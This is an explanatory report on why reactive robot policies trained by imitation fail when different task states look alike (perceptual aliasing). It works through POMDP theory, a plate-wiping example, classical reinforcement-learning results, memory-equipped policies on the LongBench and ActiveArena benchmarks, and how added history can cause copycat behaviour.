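# Why reactive robot policies fail when different states look the same

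## Reactive policies and observations that look alike

A robot policy is a learned function that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Most policies that researchers now train for handling objects are reactive: they compute the next movement from the current camera images, or a short window of recent ones, and keep nothing else from earlier in the task. This works when the current view shows what remains to be done, as a half-laid table shows which plates are missing, but not when two stages of a task look the same and need different actions. If a robot has to press a button twice, and the button springs back after each press, a reactive policy may press it once, press it three times, or keep pressing. Researchers call this ambiguity perceptual aliasing, and most remedies give the robot some kind of memory.

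### How a policy learns from demonstrations

Most of these policies are trained by imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task dozens or hundreds of times while a computer records the robot's observations and the actions the person commands. An observation o consists of the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and gripper, and usually a written instruction, all at one moment. Training adjusts a neural network to assign a high probability to each recorded action a given the recorded observation o. It does this by minimising the sum of −log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs, where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a on receiving o.

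A policy that closely fits the recordings can still fail in a rollout, which is one attempt at the task by the trained policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the familiar reason that a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, leads to observations the demonstrations do not cover. More and better demonstrations can fix much of that. Perceptual aliasing is a separate problem because it remains even when the network fits the recordings perfectly.

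Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are vision-language models pretrained on images and text from the web and then trained further to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the standard form as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ is the observation at time step t and Aₜ is an action chunk, the next H actions predicted together. The robot executes all or part of the chunk before the policy receives a new observation. Chunks reduce the build-up of small errors and have become standard in recent VLAs for manipulation.

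Researchers often use three policies as memoryless baselines to measure what memory adds. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the current images, until a usable chunk of actions remains. π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, generates its chunks by flow matching, a related method in which the network learns to carry random noise along a path to an action. Its successor, π0.5, also predicts the current subtask as text before it acts, and it learned from a wider mix of data so that it could work in homes that were not in its training data. All three can represent several quite different movements as correct answers to one observation.

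Kadam and Parsa call most VLAs "effectively Markovian", meaning that they act as if the current observation contained everything relevant. They give two reasons why these models don't look further back. Long image histories take a lot of computation to process, and policies trained on them can learn to rely on cues that merely correlate with the right action. Some systems, such as the early robot transformer RT-1, do take in a few recent frames, but *MemBodied* (2026) notes that the generalist VLAs it reviews are still limited to a bounded history of this kind or to one action chunk.

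### States, histories and beliefs

The standard mathematical model for a robot that cannot sense everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step t, the world is in a state sₜ, which includes every fact that matters for what happens next and for whether the task succeeds. The robot receives only an observation oₜ, whose probability O(oₜ | sₜ) depends on the state, and then executes an action aₜ. The world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Hidden state is whatever matters for the next action but is missing from oₜ, such as the contents of a closed drawer or the number of times the robot has already wiped a plate.

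The history is everything the robot has sensed and done since the episode began, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). Policies differ in how much of it they use:

- A strictly reactive policy, π(aₜ | oₜ), uses the last entry alone.
- A windowed policy, π(aₜ | oₜ₋w, …, oₜ), uses the last few observations. It is still reactive in the sense of this report, since everything older than w steps is lost to it.
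- A history-conditioned policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), can use all of it.

*MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (Volovikov, Nurtayev and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as needing memory if the best possible history-conditioned policy succeeds more often than the best possible reactive one. Whether a task needs memory therefore doesn't depend on how any particular network performs.

A robot can usually replace the raw history with a belief state, bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ), which gives the probability of each possible state given everything so far. The robot can update this belief with Bayes' rule after every action and observation. In a POMDP, a policy that acts on the belief can do as well as one that acts on the full history. When the history determines the hidden facts, the belief assigns probability 1 to one state.

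Perceptual aliasing now usually means that two states produce the same or nearly the same observation but call for different actions. Chrisman's *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (1992) gives the example of a robot that sees only forward and must decide whether to back up, which depends on whether a battery charger is behind it. *UniMem* (Osterberg, Wang and Schwager, 2026) defines aliasing in a set of demonstrations as two moments i and j with similar observations (oᵢ ≈ oⱼ) but different actions (aᵢ ≠ aⱼ), where the action depends on what happened earlier. Its simplest example is an arm that moves forward and then back along one path, so every point on the path is paired with two opposite actions.

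Demonstrations sometimes disagree because more than one action is correct, as when one person steers around an obstacle on the left and another on the right. A policy that picks one of these actions at random does well, and diffusion and flow-matching policies are popular partly because they handle this kind of disagreement. Under aliasing, the demonstrations disagree in the same way, but only one action is right at any given moment, depending on what happened earlier. A single observation-action pair is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so the policy learns to choose freely in both.

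The effect shows up on very simple tasks. Osterberg and colleagues had π0.5 pick up a box and put it down once in simulation. Without memory, it succeeded in only 52% of trials because it confused the lifting phase with the lowering phase. Their own version, which stores images and short text notes at key events, succeeded in every trial.

### A plate that needs three wipes

We can calculate the harm from aliasing exactly in a small example. A robot must wipe a plate exactly N times and then withdraw its arm. It can recognise an unwiped plate, so it always makes the first wipe. After every wipe, the scene looks the same, with a clean plate, the cloth in the gripper and the arm in its resting position above. We call this repeated observation o′.

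At o′ a memoryless policy has one rule, whatever the count. Say it stops with probability q and wipes again with probability 1 − q. To succeed it must wipe again after each of the first N − 1 wipes and then stop after the last, so

P(success) = q(1 − q)^(N−1).

The derivative with respect to q is (1 − q)^(N−2) · (1 − Nq), which is zero at the best choice, q = 1/N. For N = 3, the best success rate is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, about 15%. A counter that distinguishes one, two and three wipes would raise the success rate to 100%.

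The table gives the outcomes for this best memoryless policy at several values of N.

| Wipes required | Stops too early | Stops correctly | Wipes too often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 55.6% | 14.8% | 29.6% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 8.2% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 61.3% | 3.9% | 34.9% |

For large N, the success rate falls roughly as 0.37/N. The average number of wipes is 1/q, which equals N exactly, but the robot wipes most plates too few or too many times.

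A policy trained by imitation learns from correct demonstrations, each of which passes through o′ exactly N times. The person wipes again the first N − 1 times and stops the last time. The policy assigns this sequence of choices probability q(1 − q)^(N−1), which is also its probability of success. Training that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations therefore gives q = 1/N. This is already the best memoryless policy for the task, and it succeeds 15% of the time. A larger network or ten thousand more demonstrations would only make the estimate of q = 1/3 more precise.

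Other ways of turning the recordings into a policy do worse. For N = 3, the person wiped again at o′ two times out of three, so a policy that always takes the most common action there never stops wiping and never succeeds. A network that learned to output the average of the recorded movements would blend "lower the cloth" with "withdraw the arm" into a movement that no demonstrator made.

Real tasks come close to this set-up. In *FM-VLA* (2026), a robot wipes a bowl with a sponge for one, two or three rounds, as instructed, and then releases the sponge. If the bowl looked the same after every round, a memoryless policy could still read the number N from the instruction and stop after each round with probability 1/N. It would always succeed when asked for one round, 25% of the time for two and 15% of the time for three, which averages 47%. That score can be mistaken for a weak ability to count,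 although the policy does not count. The same robot also has to press a button a set number of times, and the button moves so little that the cameras record almost nothing of each press.

*RecallFlow* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) tests a task similar to the plate task in simulation. In CountSwing, a robot swings a cube between two pads as many times as a row of indicators shows. The paper sets the chance level at 2^(−N), which is the plate formula with q = 1/2 and averages 11.7% over the task. Diffusion Policy scored 10.0%, and a memoryless flow-matching policy scored 6.3%. Setting q = 1/N gives a slightly higher success rate for three or more swings, but both policies scored below even the q = 1/2 level. Both ran deterministically, without random sampling at test time, which may have prevented some of the lucky stops that the formula counts.

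### What a short window and an action chunk can bridge

Giving the policy the last few seconds of video may not make the observations distinguishable. If each wipe takes 8 seconds and the window covers 2, the window shows the last quarter of a wiping stroke over a clean plate at the end of both the second and third wipes. The two observations are still identical, so the same calculation applies with o′ replaced by a short clip, and the success rate is still 15%.

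The window begins to help once it covers more than a whole wipe. A window of slightly more than 8 seconds still contains the unwiped plate when the first wipe ends, so the policy can recognize that moment and always continue. The ends of the second and third wipes still look the same, so the problem is now equivalent to a plate that needs two wipes, and success rises to 25%. A window of slightly more than 16 seconds also distinguishes the end of the second wipe, and the policy can then succeed every time. In general, a window that reaches back over m whole wipes reduces the N-wipe problem to one with N − m wipes. The window must reach back to the last view that distinguishes the cases, and one that falls a second short may not help at all.

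Zhang and colleagues found that kind of jump on CountSwing, where Diffusion Policy scored 10.3% with the frames of the past 16 steps, no better than without them, and 99.0% with 120 steps. In a second simulation, a fixed window became too short as the task grew. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of subtasks in which the robot returns to an identical home position after every attempt. A policy with a window of 36 steps completed 60.0% of episodes with six subtasks and none with ten, while one with a window of 12 steps completed none of either. Both results come from policies trained on a task built to need memory, and they provide little evidence about how a long window affects policies in general.

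Action chunks can keep a policy from having to act on ambiguous observations. The robot carries out the actions in a chunk in order without consulting the camera again, so the chunk serves as a plan for its own duration. When a robot lifts a box and then lowers it, for example, the camera image halfway up is the same as the image halfway down. If one chunk begins while the box is still on the table and runs until it is back there, the policy never has to choose actions from the ambiguous images. If the chunk ends in mid-air, the policy must choose its next actions from an image that doesn't show whether the box should go up or down.

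The chunk length that matters is the number of actions the robot executes before the next query, which Volovikov and colleagues write as K_exec. It may be smaller than the predicted length H. In the plate task, a two-second chunk carries the arm through part of a stroke, and the next observation clearly shows a stroke in progress. At the end of the stroke the observation is o′ again, and the previous chunk has left no record of how many chunks came before it. Only a chunk of about 24 seconds, issued while the plate was still visibly unwiped, would cover the whole job, but the robot would not react if the plate slipped during that time.

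### The classical results

The theory behind these numbers is more than thirty years old and comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) studied a program that moves blocks while attending to at most two objects at a time, and whose only input is a string of 20 bits. They observed that one arrangement of blocks gives different inputs, depending on which objects the program attends to, and that two different arrangements can give the same input. They named this overlap perceptual aliasing.

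The main example is a row of eight states, numbered 0 to 6 and followed by a goal, with two actions, left and right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 5,000, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards worth less, so a state d steps from the goal is worth 5,000 · γ^(d−1). Moving right is always best. The example then adds sensors that confuse state 2 with state 5.

The agent's estimate for the merged input falls between the true values of the two states. State 4 leads into the merged input one step later, so its estimate is lower than the merged input's. In state 3, the agent therefore estimates a higher value to its left than to its right, and it turns back, away from the goal. Whitehead and Ballard showed that the agent abandons the correct policy even when it starts with it, and keeps oscillating among policies.

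States 2 and 5 require the same action here, so they would not count as aliased under the later definition, and a policy that imitated correct demonstrations would learn to go right. The instability comes from the learning algorithm. Imitation avoids it but still has trouble with states that look the same and need different actions.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, asked how much an agent loses on that half if it has no memory. Their example has two states that produce the same observation, and two actions, A and B. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and switches to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the state unchanged. The rewarded action is A in one state and B in the other. These rules determine the sum of discounted rewards for four kinds of agent, and the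 last column gives its value for R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Agent | Payoffs | Discounted sum | R = 1, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses the true state | R at every step | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Memoryless, always the same action | At best R once, then −R for ever | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |
| Memoryless, A or B with probability 1/2 | 0 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates A and B | At worst −R once, then R for ever | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |

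Singh and colleagues drew four facts from the example:

- Confusing just two states can cost an agent an arbitrarily large amount, because the loss grows with R. They offered this against the hope that ordinary algorithms would degrade gracefully as more of the state went out of view.
- The best random memoryless policy can be better than the best deterministic one by any margin.
- The best random memoryless policy can still be worse, by any margin, than the best policy of an agent that senses the state.
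- The best policy may have to change over time, as the alternating one does.

The fourth fact involves memory. Whatever the state was before, action A always leaves the world in the state where B is rewarded, and B always leaves it in the state where A is rewarded. An agent that remembers its last action therefore starts with an even split between the two states but knows the hidden state after one move. Singh and colleagues did not pursue such policies because they wanted to learn memoryless ones, and a policy that changes with time must at least remember how much time has passed. A clock would also solve the plate task if every wipe took exactly 8 seconds, but it would fail as soon as the robot paused or dropped the cloth.

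The policies rank in the same order on the plate, where the deterministic one scores 0, the random one 4/27 and the one that remembers 1. In the years after 1994, researchers looked for good random memoryless policies as an alternative that needed less computation than estimating the hidden state, but this search was also hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, cites a proof by Michael Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case.

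Liu and colleagues extend the deterministic case to robots that retry. A robot at its home position beside a button may see the same view before a press, after a failed press and after a successful one. Suppose each of N subtasks has one strategy that works, the robot's best first guess is right with probability ρ, and a failed attempt leaves its input unchanged. A deterministic policy then repeats the same guess on every retry, so it completes all N subtasks with probability at most ρ^N. With two equally likely strategies and ten subtasks, that bound is less than one in a thousand. A random policy would eventually try the other strategy, as the second of the 1994 facts implies.

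### When the scene does the remembering

Some long tasks don't require memory inside the policy, because the environment often holds a record of what has happened. Peshkin and colleagues give everyday examples, such as tying a string round a finger or putting a book by the door so as not to leave it at home. They also describe a cart that travels between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot sense whether it is loaded. Between the two points, the same observation can require going either way, depending on the load. They add a single bit to the cart's observation, which the cart sets at the unloading point and clears at the loading point. A purely reactive policy then behaves optimally.

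A robot wiping a plate could keep count with ordinary objects, for instance by moving one of three tokens aside after each wipe. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, point out that a policy can also encode what it needs in its own pose, so an arm that rests a little further left after each wipe records the count in its joint positions. They treat this as a problem for measuring memory, because a network with no internal memory may pass a memory test this way.

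The same work defines precisely how much a robot must remember and for how long. For example, a robot sees one cue for which side to grasp and another for which slot to use, and then it waits. Neither cue affects its action during the wait, but it must remember both, which takes 2 bits if each cue has two values. After the grasp it needs only the slot cue, which is 1 bit, and after the placement it needs neither. If the slot cue will be shown again before the placement, the robot does not need to remember it until then. Similarly, in the plate example, the robot should wipe again after either one or two wipes, but it must remember how many it has done because the action after the next wipe differs.

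Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize the general idea in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that another particular observation came earlier. For example, a folded page corner shows that somebody had the page open when the corner was unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about the next observation.

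In the simulations, agents could learn to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid with smaller networks when a path was visible on the floor. An agent with 16 weights per action and the shortest path in view earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. The experiment supports the theorem only loosely, because a line leading to the goal guides the agent as well as recording where it has been, and some of the other paths gave no such advantage.

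A policy that learns by imitation is also limited to the marks that its demonstrators left. Demonstrators who count wipes in their heads return the arm to the same place after each one and have no reason to move a counter aside, so their recordings contain the right actions but no visible sign of the reason for them.

Length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a task needs memory. Volovikov and colleagues observe that a long sequence can stay reactive if each intermediate result makes the next action evident, while a short task needs memory if identical observations call for different actions. Laying a table for twelve takes many minutes, but a robot can see what is missing at every point. Wiping a plate three times takes only 24 seconds, but the robot has to remember how many wipes it has done because the plate can look the same after each one.

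## LongBench: long tasks and ambiguous tasks tested apart

A robot can fail a half-minute task even if it always chooses the right next step. If it completes each of ten steps 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes the task in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). These failures are execution errors, in which the observation is enough to determine the next action but the robot performs it badly or too late. Under aliasing, the robot may move perfectly but take the wrong action because different states look the same. A low score on a long task could come from either problem, and memory mainly helps with aliasing.

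Execution errors can look like memory errors. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026) describes a real arm whose program stores the state of the task in a form researchers can read at every step. In two failed button-pressing rollouts, the stored state was correct before the arm moved. In one, jitter in the arm then caused an extra press, and in the other, the press was so shallow that the completion check missed it. An observer would probably have blamed the robot's counting.

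To separate the two causes, *LongBench* (Chen, Jia et al., 2026) groups long tasks by whether they are also ambiguous.

### Ten tasks on one arm

LongBench, published in April 2026, uses a single real arm with one camera above the table and one on the wrist. It has ten tasks with 100 demonstrations each. In five, which Chen and colleagues call context-independent, the current view, the arm's position and the instruction determine the next action. In the other five, the context-dependent tasks, that information is not enough to determine it.

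The demonstrations in the two groups are about equally long, averaging 685 and 676 steps (roughly 34 seconds at 20 steps per second), so length alone can't explain a difference in scores between the groups.

The five context-independent tasks are hard to execute for several reasons. In the drawer task, the robot opens the top drawer, puts an object in, closes it, and then takes another object out of the middle drawer. A mistake at one stage can make the next impossible. In block stacking, small placement errors add up. In the conveyor task, the robot must grasp an object from a moving belt before it passes out of reach. The other two tasks are sorting waste into the right areas and threading a rope through two holes.

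Six policies each attempted every task ten times, for 600 rollouts in all. Chen and colleagues divided each task into five to ten steps and scored each attempt by the percentage of steps completed. Every policy predicted 16 actions at a time and executed all of them before taking a new observation. Each chunk of 16 actions lasts 0.8 seconds, which is too short to get a robot past many ambiguous views.

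### Four kinds of ambiguity

Chen and colleagues sort the context-dependent tasks by what the current view leaves out:

- Completion ambiguity: the view looks like that of a finished task. In "repeat placement", the robot must move a block onto a plate exactly twice, and after the first time the block already lies on the plate.
- Count ambiguity: the view does not show how often the robot has repeated an action. In "wipe plate", it must wipe exactly twice between two other jobs, which are to throw away the object on the plate and then the object on the table.
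- Subtask-branch ambiguity: similar views belong to different parts of the task and need incompatible actions. In "swap blocks", the robot moves two blocks onto a plate and back to where they came from, so a gripper holding a block above the plate may be delivering it or removing it.
- Cross-episode ambiguity: similar views occur in episodes that need different actions. In "hide block", a block lies under one of two funnels and the robot must move it under the other, after which the scene looks as it did at the start. If the block begins on the left in one episode and on the right in another, the covered scene looks the same in both.

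These are all cases of perceptual aliasing, but they differ in which hidden fact the robot has to know. A task can have several labels. "Hide block" has all of them except count, and "repeat placement" has both completion and count. Each type's score is the average over all tasks with that label, so one unusual result on "hide block" changes three of the four scores.

The fifth task, "vase sticks", requires the robot to put exactly three sticks into a vase when three to five lie on the table. Chen and colleagues label it as having both completion ambiguity and cross-episode ambiguity. It may be less ambiguous if the camera clearly shows how many sticks are already in the vase.

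### MemoryVLA's memory bank

Four of the six policies use only the current frame: π0, Diffusion Policy, OpenVLA-OFT (a VLA fine-tuned to output a whole chunk in one pass) and SmolVLA (a small VLA built for efficiency). CronusVLA combines features from several frames. MemoryVLA stores features from earlier in the episode in a memory bank (Shi, Xie and colleagues, *MemoryVLA*, 2025), which it uses in four steps each time it predicts a chunk.

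1. The network turns the current image into 256 vectors that hold visual detail. A language model combines the image with the instruction and produces one more vector, which summarises the situation.
2. These current vectors serve as a query q to the bank. The network computes softmax(qKᵀ/√d)·V, where V contains the stored vectors, K contains the same vectors with a code for the time of each, and d is their length. The result is a weighted average of the past, in which the entries that best match the query count most. Visual detail and summaries have separate streams.
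3. A learned gate g, with values between 0 and 1, mixes the retrieved vectors H with the current vectors x to give x̃ = g⊙H + (1 − g)⊙x, where ⊙ multiplies component by component. The part of the network that generates actions receives x̃.
4. The bank stores x̃. Once it holds more than L entries, it compares each entry with its neighbour in time and replaces the most similar pair with their average.

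The third and fourth steps together could allow the bank to count. The bank stores the mixture x̃, which already contains some information from earlier entries, so the entry written after the second wipe can differ from the one written after the first, even if the two camera images match. But the bank has no built-in counter, and training has to produce this behaviour from the recorded actions alone.

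Merging keeps the bank small. A demonstration of "wipe plate" averages 651 steps, or about 41 chunks. If the policy writes one entry per chunk, it has to merge entries about 25 times to stay within a bank of 16. Merging shortens stretches in which little happens and tends to preserve distinctive moments. But the rule is based on similarity, so it may merge away a button press that barely changes the picture, because the entries before and after it are very similar. *Mem4Act* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection, that merging by a fixed similarity rule and training on actions constrain the bank's contents only indirectly.

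Shi and colleagues compared MemoryVLA with CogACT, a memoryless VLA, on 12 real tasks. MemoryVLA scored 85 against CogACT's 76 on six general tasks, and 83 against 57 on six long tasks that depend on earlier events. On pressing buttons in sequence, it scored 58 against 15. The gain was largest on tasks where memory should matter, which is some evidence that the memory bank was responsible.

The choice of 16 entries has weaker support. In simulation, the success rate was 71.9% with 16 entries and 67.7% with either 4 or 64. That difference is four rollouts out of 96, on tasks that need little memory, such as putting a spoon on a towel. The successor, *MemoryVLA++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), keeps the memory bank and adds a network that predicts future scenes. Its score on the memory-dependent real tasks is also 83.

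### What the six policies scored

The table shows the average scores on LongBench. The last two columns average the two tasks labeled count ("wipe plate" and "repeat placement") and the two labeled branch ("swap blocks" and "hide block").

| Policy | Uses past frames | Context-independent | Context-dependent | Count | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | 86.3 | 37.3 | 51.9 | 11.5 |
| Diffusion Policy | No | 51.2 | 21.2 | 38.2 | 6.5 |
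| SmolVLA | No | 46.6 | 42.6 | 43.8 | 38.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 32.7 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| MemoryVLA | Yes | 49.1 | 45.3 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| CronusVLA | Yes | 42.4 | 32.8 | 40.0 | 17.0 |

π0 is much the best policy when the view settles the action. It scored 73.3 on the conveyor task, where no other policy exceeded 13.3. On the ambiguous tasks it fell to 37.3, behind both MemoryVLA and SmolVLA. MemoryVLA lost only 3.8 points between the groups, from 49.1 to 45.3. It would be natural to credit the memory bank, but SmolVLA has no memory and lost only 4.0.

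MemoryVLA had the highest average on the count tasks, 55.0, just ahead of π0 at 51.9. Its lead comes entirely from "wipe plate", where it scored 82.5 and the next best policy scored 68.8. On "repeat placement" it scored 27.5, below SmolVLA (43.8) and π0 (38.8). Both tasks require the robot to count to two, so a general ability to count should have helped with each.

The branch tasks were harder, and three of the four memoryless policies scored below 12. MemoryVLA reached 30.0, which Chen and colleagues describe as a modest gain. SmolVLA, the fourth memoryless policy, reached 38.5 because of an odd result on "hide block", where it scored 55.0, compared with 24.0 for MemoryVLA and 0 for π0. SmolVLA can't have remembered where the block was, but it may have been good at the steps that need no memory. The robot has to move the funnels aside in any case, and the block is then in plain view.

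Partial credit makes such results hard to interpret. Much of "wipe plate" is picking things up and throwing them away, so a robot can score many points without counting the wipes. The scoring formula also does not penalize unnecessary actions, although a third wipe is as wrong as a missing one.

### How much of the failure is aliasing?

π0 gives the clearest estimate. It lost 13.7 of 100 points on the context-independent tasks and 62.7 on the others. If both groups were equally hard to execute, ambiguity would account for the extra 49 points, nearly four-fifths of the loss. The design does not guarantee that they are, because the groups differ in their objects and movements as well as in what the camera shows. A tighter test would use one task in two versions, for instance wiping a plate with and without a visible counter beside it.

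The same calculation is almost meaningless for a policy that executes badly. MemoryVLA scored only about half the points even when nothing was ambiguous, so its score had less room to fall when ambiguity was added. Its small gap also depends on the conveyor task, where it scored 10.0. Leaving out that task would raise its context-independent average to 58.9 and more than triple the gap to 13.6 points, for a reason unrelated to memory.

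Sample size limits the finer comparisons. With ten trials and a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for one task is about ±30 points, according to *RoboLab* (2026), which recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about single tasks. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 real rollouts per task, policy and condition, and warns that many robotics papers risk "measuring statistical noise". Partial credit helps to some extent, since *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that measures of progress separate two policies in fewer rollouts than a pass-or-fail score does.

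Each LongBench group average comes from 50 rollouts, so its confidence interval is at most about ±14 points. π0's 49-point fall is far too large to be sampling noise. MemoryVLA's 2.7-point lead over SmolVLA on the ambiguous tasks could easily be noise, and so could its 3.1-point lead over π0 on the count tasks, which comes from 20 rollouts per policy.

The policies also differ in much more than memory, and more rollouts would not fix that. They started from different pretrained models, and each followed its own published training recipe. When MemoryVLA beats π0 on one task and loses on another, its memory bank is only one of many possible causes. Chen and colleagues accept this and call their analysis "diagnostic rather than causal".

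A policy with access to the past should get further before it fails, but MemoryVLA and CronusVLA often completed only a few steps of "repeat placement" and "hide block". Chen and colleagues suggest that these policies kept the wrong cues, or settled too early on a wrong interpretation of the history. Ordinary execution errors, such as dropping the block, would produce the same pattern. The best average on "repeat placement" was 43.8, which is fewer than four of its eight steps, so many rollouts may have ended before the robot had to decide whether to stop.

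### The same scene with and without memory

*ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) makes a comparison that holds more things constant. It uses a simulated two-armed robot that can turn its torso and tilt its head. The robot works at a table that curves halfway around it and is too wide to see in one view, so it has to remember what it saw on one side while it works on the other. The benchmark has 35 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations.

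To show what a lack of memory does, Li and colleagues compared π0.5 alone with MemER, using the same random seed and instruction for both. In MemER, a second model selects past images to keep and gives π0.5 the subtask to carry out.

In one pair of rollouts, the robot had to arrange a large, a medium and a small block from left to right. Once the medium block was in place beside the large one, MemER went to look for the small block, but π0.5 kept going back to handle the medium block.

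The other pair involved a block with a coloured patch on its back. The robot had to pick it up, turn it to see the colour, turn it back and put it on the pad of that colour. Turning the block back hid the patch. MemER chose the matching pad. π0.5 could inspect the block but didn't retain the colour, so it kept repeating the inspection and never placed the block.

Li and colleagues chose these rollouts to illustrate the failure, so they don't show how common it is. Across all 35 tasks, with 50 rollouts each, π0.5 succeeded in 16.9% of rollouts and MemER in 35.3%. The failures fall into three groups, according to whether the robot ever saw all the relevant objects and whether they were all in its final view. The shares below are of all rollouts, calculated from the published shares of failures.

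| Outcome | π0.5 | MemER |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 16.9% | 35.3% |
| Never saw every relevant object | 17.4% | 5.9% |
| Saw them all, but not all in the final view | 33.8% | 9.0% |
| All in the final view, still failed | 31.9% | 49.8% |

With MemER, far fewer rollouts ended with a relevant object out of view, but more failed with everything in view. Li and colleagues attribute the failures in the last row to later decisions and control. Aliasing probably causes some of them too, because the criterion only checks whether an object is visible. A grey block with its coloured side turned away counts as in view, even though the robot can't see the colour it needs to know.

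MemER also adds a second model and subtask instructions, so its advantage over π0.5 is not due to stored images alone. Li and colleagues tested the effect of stored images more directly by training their own network with and without them and keeping the rest of the set-up the same. The network succeeded in 27.4% of rollouts without stored images and in 63.0% when it saved a frame after every action chunk and kept the last 12. In scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds and more clutter, it succeeded in 6.1% without stored images and 47.6% with them. When it saved a frame only on predicting that a new subtask had begun, it succeeded in 28.1% of rollouts in familiar scenes, hardly more than with no memory. Li and colleagues attribute this to mistimed predictions, which kept the useful views out of memory.

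## Why giving a policy more past frames can make it worse

Past frames can show whether a robot is on its second wipe or its third when the current frame can't, and 120 steps of history were enough to resolve the aliasing on CountSwing. But researchers have repeatedly found that adding past frames makes a policy perform worse on the robot, even when it predicts the demonstrated actions more accurately. The policy may learn to copy its last action, it encounters histories that no demonstration contains, and the extra images slow it down.

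### Copying the last action

A demonstrator's arm moves smoothly, so each command is usually almost the same as the one before it. A network given two consecutive frames can work out the previous command from how far the arm moved between them, then use the shortcut of repeating that command.

Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the demonstrator changes action 10 times, for example from reaching to closing the gripper. A policy that always repeats the demonstrator's previous action is wrong only at those 10 steps, so it is 95% accurate. When the policy controls the robot, however, the previous action is its own, so it repeats its first action forever.

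Training penalises those 10 mistakes, but they make up only 5% of the data, and the cue for each change may be as small as a fingertip touching a handle. The usual check, prediction error on held-out demonstrations, doesn't reveal the problem because copying is right 95% of the time there too.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the term causal confusion for the general failure. In its example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network therefore learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions well but drives badly, while the same network with the dashboard masked drives well.

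To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a simulated one-legged hopper and three Atari games. In the games, a small number in the corner of the screen showed the last action. Networks with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the actions in unseen demonstrations more accurately but scored lower in play.

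Dequan Wang and others tested driving networks in a video game with realistic streets. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove worse in the game, with a distance score of 145 against 269 and almost twice as many collisions.

To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets on the task. For the car and the hopper, tens of trial episodes were enough to find the inputs that determined the expert's actions. The method needs either trials or an expert who can answer questions, and it must first split camera images into separate variables.

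Wen, Lin and colleagues (*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, 2020) used the term "copycat problem" for the case in which the misleading input is the previous action. They expected it whenever the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs. They tested six simulated robots, hiding velocities so that one frame did not show the full state, and gave each policy two frames.

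A small network trained to predict each action from the previous nine was more accurate on the imitator's actions than on the expert's in all six tasks. On the hopper, its error for the imitator was one-eighth of its error for the expert. Some imitators of a running robot never began to move, and an imitator of a walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended. Policies whose actions were more predictable from past actions tended to earn less reward.

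Even so, the policy did better with two frames than with one in five of the six tasks. On the running robot, its average reward was 820 with two frames and −38 with one, compared with 1,336 for the expert. In these tests, copying reduced the benefit of history but usually did not cancel it.

Wen and colleagues countered this problem by training a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and training the policy to make that network fail. The second network also received the current action, so the policy had no reason to discard information that the two actions share. Reward on the walking robot rose from 592 to 1,296, about half of the expert's 2,428. The gains were not significant when the policy used camera images, as most robot policies do.

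### Predicting past actions

Recent policies may have the opposite problem of relying too little on past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar predictability test to three simulated manipulation tasks. Older policies, which output a single best action, copied past actions more than the demonstrators did. In diffusion policies given long histories, the link between one action and the next was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations.

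One fix, past-token prediction, makes the policy output the actions it has already taken as well as future ones. With a 16-frame window, the policy reconstructs the actions from that whole period before predicting the next ones. The part of the network that generates actions therefore has to retain information from the older frames. CAMP uses the same target to train a recurrent state.

During a task, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences, each with a reconstructed past and a proposed future. The robot then executes the future from the candidate whose past best matches what it actually did. Using five candidates instead of one added about 5 percentage points on three difficult tasks.

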